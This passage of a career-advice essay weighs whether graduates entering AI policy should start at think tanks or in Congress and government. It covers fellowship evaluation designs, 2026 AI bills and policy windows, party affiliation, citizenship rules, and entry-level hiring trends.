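Some people above the line would fail to find a suitable office, and some below it would get in later. Alexander, who now directs the programme, applied unsuccessfully in about 2006 and became a fellow in 2009. The researchers could adjust for this. If 90 percent of those just above the line and 10 percent of those just below it eventually became fellows, the two groups' fellowship rates would differ by 80 percentage points. A difference of 0.32 standard deviations in test scores would then imply that the fellowship itself had an effect of 0.32 ÷ 0.8, or 0.4 standard deviations.

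The study would need at least 150 people on each side of the line to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.32. AAAS takes 150 to 200 new fellows a year. If about 35 applicants a year were close enough to the line on each side, the study would need four or five years of applicants. A study of TechCongress, which takes 15 fellows a year, would need decades of applicants.

Everyone would take the same tests when they applied and again three years later, including people who had left policy. To measure analytical skill, the researchers could give participants a file of studies, some badly flawed, and a day to assess an unfamiliar proposal, such as a rule on reporting AI accidents. Graders would check whether participants noticed the flaws and were as uncertain as the evidence warranted. To measure political skill, the researchers could ask participants to read about a real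 but little-known bill, name the people whose support it needed, predict which amendments would survive, and draft a compromise. Former committee staff could grade the drafts and compare the predictions with what happened. Graders should not know who had been a fellow or where anyone had worked.

This would show what a fellowship adds to whatever the near misses did instead, but not whether research should come before government. Horizon could test that more directly, because it places people in think tanks, Congress and the executive branch and gives them all the same training beforehand. It could ask applicants willing to work in both a think tank and Congress to let a lottery decide the order. Half would spend a year at a think tank and then a year in Congress, and the rest would do the reverse. Tests after one year would compare what each setting teaches. After two years, everyone would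 have done both jobs, so a difference in scores between the groups would be due to the order. A third test a year later would show whether the difference lasted.

Horizon would have to let junior fellows work in Congress, which it currently doesn't, or the study would leave out the beginners who most need the answer. The study would also need many cohorts, or help from other programmes. If 20 people a year agreed to the lottery, each group would gain ten a year, and reaching 150 in each would take 15 years.

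For much less money, programmes could look up the finalists they turned down, using public profiles as Linos and colleagues did, and publish their career outcomes beside those of their fellows. If 90 percent of fellows and 80 percent of rejected finalists were working in policy three years later, applicants could see that the fellowship probably raised the share by at most ten percentage points.

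## How timelines, party ties, citizenship and hiring change the choice

Two graduates could agree on what a think tank and a congressional office teach and still be right to choose differently, for reasons that better evidence about training wouldn't change. One may expect Congress to settle the main rules for AI within three years. The other may be an Indian citizen on a student visa, whom almost no federal agency could pay.

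### Deadlines

Policy windows can open and close quickly. 80,000 Hours points out that Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the September 11 attacks, and new meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*. When COVID-19 arrived, governments turned to people who had worked on biosecurity for years. Someone who takes up a subject only after a window opens may be too late to have much influence.

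80,000 Hours recommends that people who expect the most important decisions about AI within three to five years start working on AI early. It suggests shorter degrees, fellowships such as Horizon or TechCongress, or jobs as congressional aides. In a footnote, it adds that some general preparation is still worthwhile unless a person is confident that human-level AI will probably arrive by 2027. Since 2027 is now a few weeks away, anyone who believes this has no time to train first.

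In the same footnote, 80,000 Hours says that people more often overestimate than underestimate how long it takes to become useful in AI policy. It offers no data for this, and it wants more people to enter the field. If it is right, though, cutting preparation short does less harm than most newcomers fear.

### The window of late 2026

Anyone starting work this winter will arrive during what looks like a policy window. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates its start to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cybersecurity abilities. Trump administration officials had dismissed AI's national security risks for months, but after the announcement their statements and actions shifted noticeably. On July 23, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors from both parties. The bill followed its discussion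 draft by seven weeks, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject.

By early December, Congress had three major AI proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

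The window could still close without a law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. That same week, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). But *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators expected no movement on that bill or its rivals. The three December proposals have one Republican backer between them, on the SAFE AI Act. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but they would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

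A newcomer hired in January 2027 is unlikely to have much effect on the text of these bills, but she has a better chance of helping to carry one out. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast. If it became law in July 2027, those measures would start in January 2029. In the meantime, officials would have to write rules, hire evaluators and decide what a safety test has to show. Someone with a year or two of experience in either research or government could help with much of that work.

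### What two more years of preparation cost

Suppose, for illustration, that each year has a 20 percent chance of a window in which Congress could pass a major AI law. The chance that at least one window opens within three years is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. Within five years, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent.

A graduate who prepares for five years instead of three therefore misses the first window because of the extra two years only if it opens in the fourth or fifth year, which happens in about 18 percent of cases. She would have missed an earlier window anyway, and she will be ready and better trained for a later one.

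The 18 percent figure understates the loss from the delay. She would be ready for the first window in 51 percent of cases with three years of preparation, but in only 33 percent with five. To make up for this, the two extra years would have to make her about 1.56 times as useful when the window opens (0.512 ÷ 0.328).

| Chance of a window each year | Opens within 3 years | Opens within 5 years | Missed because of the delay | How useful she must become, compared with 3 years' preparation |
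|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 14% | 1.23 times |
| 20% | 49% | 67% | 18% | 1.56 times |
| 40% | 78% | 92% | 14% | 2.78 times |

This arithmetic assumes that only the first window matters. If windows keep opening at the same rate over a 30-year career, the delay leaves her 25 useful years instead of 27, and she only needs to become 8 percent more useful to break even. A person who thinks the first big AI law will set the rules for decades has much more reason to hurry than someone who expects Congress to keep amending it.

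It also assumes that she contributes nothing until she finishes preparing. That is roughly true of a PhD student in another city, but much less true of a research assistant or a congressional aide, who can help with whatever comes up while learning. So the calculation is mainly an argument against long degrees, and it doesn't help much in deciding whether to start at a think tank or in Congress. If a window opened in her second year, the aide would probably be closer to the negotiations, while the assistant might know more about the subject.

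### Party labels

A job in Congress almost always ties a person to a party, and 80,000 Hours says that switching later is rare. Campaign work has much the same effect. Weaker signals, such as joining a partisan student group or registering with a party, can also help with jobs on one side and hurt with jobs on the other, especially where employers vet applicants closely.

The next two years show how this could work. A graduate who joins a Democratic office in January 2027 will work for the majority, which chairs the committees and decides which bills get a vote. But she would have very little chance of a political appointment in the executive branch before January 2029, when the next president takes office. A young Republican aide would work for the minority but have a better chance of moving to an agency. Neither can know who will win in 2028, so choosing the party whose positions they could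 defend for a decade makes more sense than choosing the one that looks useful now.

Political donations are easier to avoid than a party label, but just as hard to undo. 80,000 Hours warns that a record of giving to one party effectively locks a person into that party for many jobs. According to *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, the White House personnel office looks at party affiliation and public statements when it fills political positions, but seems to care most about donations. About 1,500 of these positions are fairly junior. The article repeats a story that a $25 donation to Hillary Clinton kept someone out of a fairly important appointment years later.

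That is hearsay, and the post's wider claims rest largely on similar stories. Still, the large online fundraising platforms report even small federal donations, so anyone can look them up. A person who is sure she will only work for one party loses little by donating to it. Someone who is undecided or hopes to serve under either party should probably not make the $25 donation.

### A public record

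Research jobs leave a different kind of record, in the form of published writing. A think tank researcher may have published ten articles by age 26, and people looking for reasons to reject her can read all of them.

Advisers disagree about how much this matters. 80,000 Hours encourages people to write about AI policy online to become known in the field. The American policy professionals who gave talks in 2021 thought it was usually worthwhile to keep a low profile online, with writing under a pseudonym as one option. Both approaches can be sensible, since applicants for research posts need work to show, while an appointee's critics will search old writing for damaging quotes. A careful estimate of how many accidents AI companies would report is unlikely to upset either party. A post mocking a senator could cause trouble for years and wouldn't help much with a research application.

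A researcher's employer and its funders also become part of her record, even though she has little say over them. Nearly four years after Jason Matheny left the Biden White House, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) reported that he and the staff he hired there had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, which some people called a conflict of interest. Newcomers can at least find out who funds a post before they accept it.

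The career civil service used to be the obvious choice for people who wanted to avoid party politics, because its staff stay when the president changes. It is still formally nonpartisan, but politics now plays a larger part. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, describes new committees in each agency whose duties include keeping hiring consistent with the administration's priorities, and says agency leaders will take part in the decisions.

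The administration also finalised a rule in February 2026 that makes it easier to dismiss career officials whose jobs influence policy. PolitiFact reported that the rule would take effect on March 9 and that one opposing group had signalled it would keep fighting the rule in court. The rule may not affect a new analyst directly, but it could apply to the jobs she hopes to hold later.

### Citizenship and security clearances

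For many foreigners in Washington, research first is the only practical option. Most federal jobs require US citizenship, and federal law bars agencies from paying most non-citizens working in the continental United States. Harvard Law School's *International Student Guide* lists some exceptions, including permanent residents who have applied for citizenship, people posted abroad and unpaid volunteers with permission to work. Few recent graduates can afford to volunteer, and agencies strongly prefer citizens even when they may hire non-citizens.

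Congress is somewhat more open because its offices can hire permanent residents, though some prefer citizens, which makes these jobs even harder to get. Many think tanks hire foreigners who have the right to work, but some posts and fellowships are closed to anyone who needs visa sponsorship. A foreign researcher may therefore have to wait years before she can alternate between research and government, since permanent residents usually need five years to qualify for citizenship. She might get a government job much sooner in her home country.

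Citizens can face delays as well. Most White House jobs, and many in defence, intelligence and foreign policy, require a security clearance, which is permission to see classified information and is open only to citizens. According to 80,000 Hours, getting one takes anywhere from months to more than a year, and drug use or worrying foreign ties can make it harder. Once granted, a clearance makes a person more competitive for other jobs that require one. A graduate interested in national security therefore has reason to apply early for a job that requires a clearance, and to keep a think tank job while waiting.

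British rules are looser in some respects. Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens and many EU citizens who settled in Britain before Brexit can apply for most civil service jobs if they have the right to work. The Indian graduate whom a US agency couldn't pay might be able to join a ministry in London if his visa allowed it. Some sensitive posts are open only to British nationals, and security clearance usually depends partly on how long someone has lived in Britain.

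EU institutions normally require officials to be citizens of a member state. The same rule generally applies to assistants to members of the European Parliament, although exceptions are possible, and the European Commission gives a small number of traineeships to citizens of other countries. Brexit therefore closed most jobs in EU institutions to British graduates. Irish graduates are unusual in being able to apply for government jobs in both London and Brussels.

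### Which entry-level jobs exist now

The US government lost more than 300,000 employees in 2025, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). The cuts included thousands of probationary workers, many of them recent hires, who are easier to dismiss than established staff. A year later, the administration was looking for young people again, according to Fortune (2026). About 7 percent of federal workers are under 30, compared with about 22 percent in the private sector, according to figures from OPM director Scott Kupor published by MeriTalk.

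Kupor (2026), in *Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans*, told agencies that at least 33 percent of the people they hire from outside government in fiscal year 2027 should be early in their careers, and that new posts should be outside the Washington area wherever the work allows. These instructions should help a graduate who wants any federal job, but they do less for one who wants to meet the people writing AI policy. OPM says the government's new recruitment site for beginners covers finance, human resources, engineering, project management and procurement, a list that doesn't include policy analysis.

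Technologists have a better opening. Tech Force, a programme that began in December 2025, puts early-career engineers into agencies for two years. Most enter at grade 13 or 14, far above the usual grades for new graduates, with salaries of about $130,000 to $195,000. OPM hoped to hire 1,000 people by the end of March 2026. In May only ten had started work, and by mid-November about 500 had, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). An official at the Department of Energy blamed some of the delay on how long it takes to bring people in after agencies choose them.

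These are technical posts, so an engineer might learn how an agency works without ever drafting a rule. What happens after two years is also uncertain, though a House bill would give Tech Force staff a quicker path to permanent jobs (Newhouse 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*).

President Trump ordered the Presidential Management Fellows Program closed. Agencies dismissed hundreds of fellows or put them on leave, according to Fortune's *Young people say they feel crushed* (2025). OPM's *Pathways Presidential Management Fellows Program* gave the remaining fellows until July 1, 2026, at the latest, to move into another appointment or leave. Another OPM document, the rule *Sunset of the Pathways Presidential Management Fellows Program*, removes the program's regulations. The program was one of four government fellowships for which Linos and her colleagues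 found a large effect, so that effect comes partly from a program nobody can now join.

Young people have noticed the cuts. In November 2026 Kupor and the transportation secretary urged students at Texas Christian University to consider federal careers, but Newhouse (2026) reports in *OPM’s federal hiring push runs up against young workers’ waning interest* that young people are losing interest in these jobs. Fewer applicants could improve the odds for those who still apply, but they would be joining an employer that recently dismissed many of its newest staff.

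Congressional and think tank programmes have survived better. Five of TechCongress's 2025 fellows became congressional staff. One, Connor Sandagata, now covers AI, export controls and data centre permits for Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican. For new graduates, the Horizon Fellowship offered a junior think tank track in 2026. New members of Congress are also hiring for January. An American graduate who wants to work on AI policy therefore now has better prospects in Congress, a state legislature or a think tank than in most federal agencies.

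Auditing may become another way into AI governance. The White House has given developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, and both the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations to check models. Junior auditors could learn how a rule works in practice without joining the government. But the first auditing firms will probably want experienced people, and it is too early to say how many beginners they will hire.

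### AI and the work that trained beginners

AI systems can now sort a senator's mail, draft the replies, summarise fifty papers and compare two versions of a bill within minutes. These tasks make up much of the work of legislative correspondents and research assistants. Nobody appears to have measured how much of this work offices have handed to AI, or whether they hire fewer juniors because of it. OPM's *Plans Are Good, Execution Is Better* says agencies must plan for how technology changes their work and the skills they need, but it doesn't show what has happened to entry-level jobs.

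Some of this work was dull but taught people something. A correspondent who writes forty letters about AI learns what the senator will and won't say. If she instead checks forty drafts written by AI, she might learn the same thing by catching drafts that say more than the senator would, or she might stop reading closely after the first several.

The loss is probably greater in research. A beginner is there to learn how to work out which smaller questions a licensing proposal depends on, and she gets little practice if an AI system does it for her. She also lacks the experience to notice what it left out. But AI can criticise her drafts at any hour, which a busy think tank director can't. Supervision is the best reason to take a junior research job, so a newcomer who can get some of it from AI needs the job less.

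AI is a poorer substitute for what a good government post offers. It can list a committee's members, but it can't earn the trust of the aide who knows the chair's private reasons for holding up a bill. This modestly strengthens the case for starting with policy work, if the office lets junior staff into meetings. AI may also make those posts scarcer. House offices already have fewer entry-level staff than a decade ago, and an office that no longer needs them to draft letters has another reason to replace them with interns.

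In either job, a beginner may learn more by trying a problem before asking AI for help, much as school pupils learned more by trying a problem before the lesson. A research assistant could spend a morning breaking down a question herself, then ask an AI system to do the same and compare the results. Where they differ, she can ask someone who has worked on the subject which is right.
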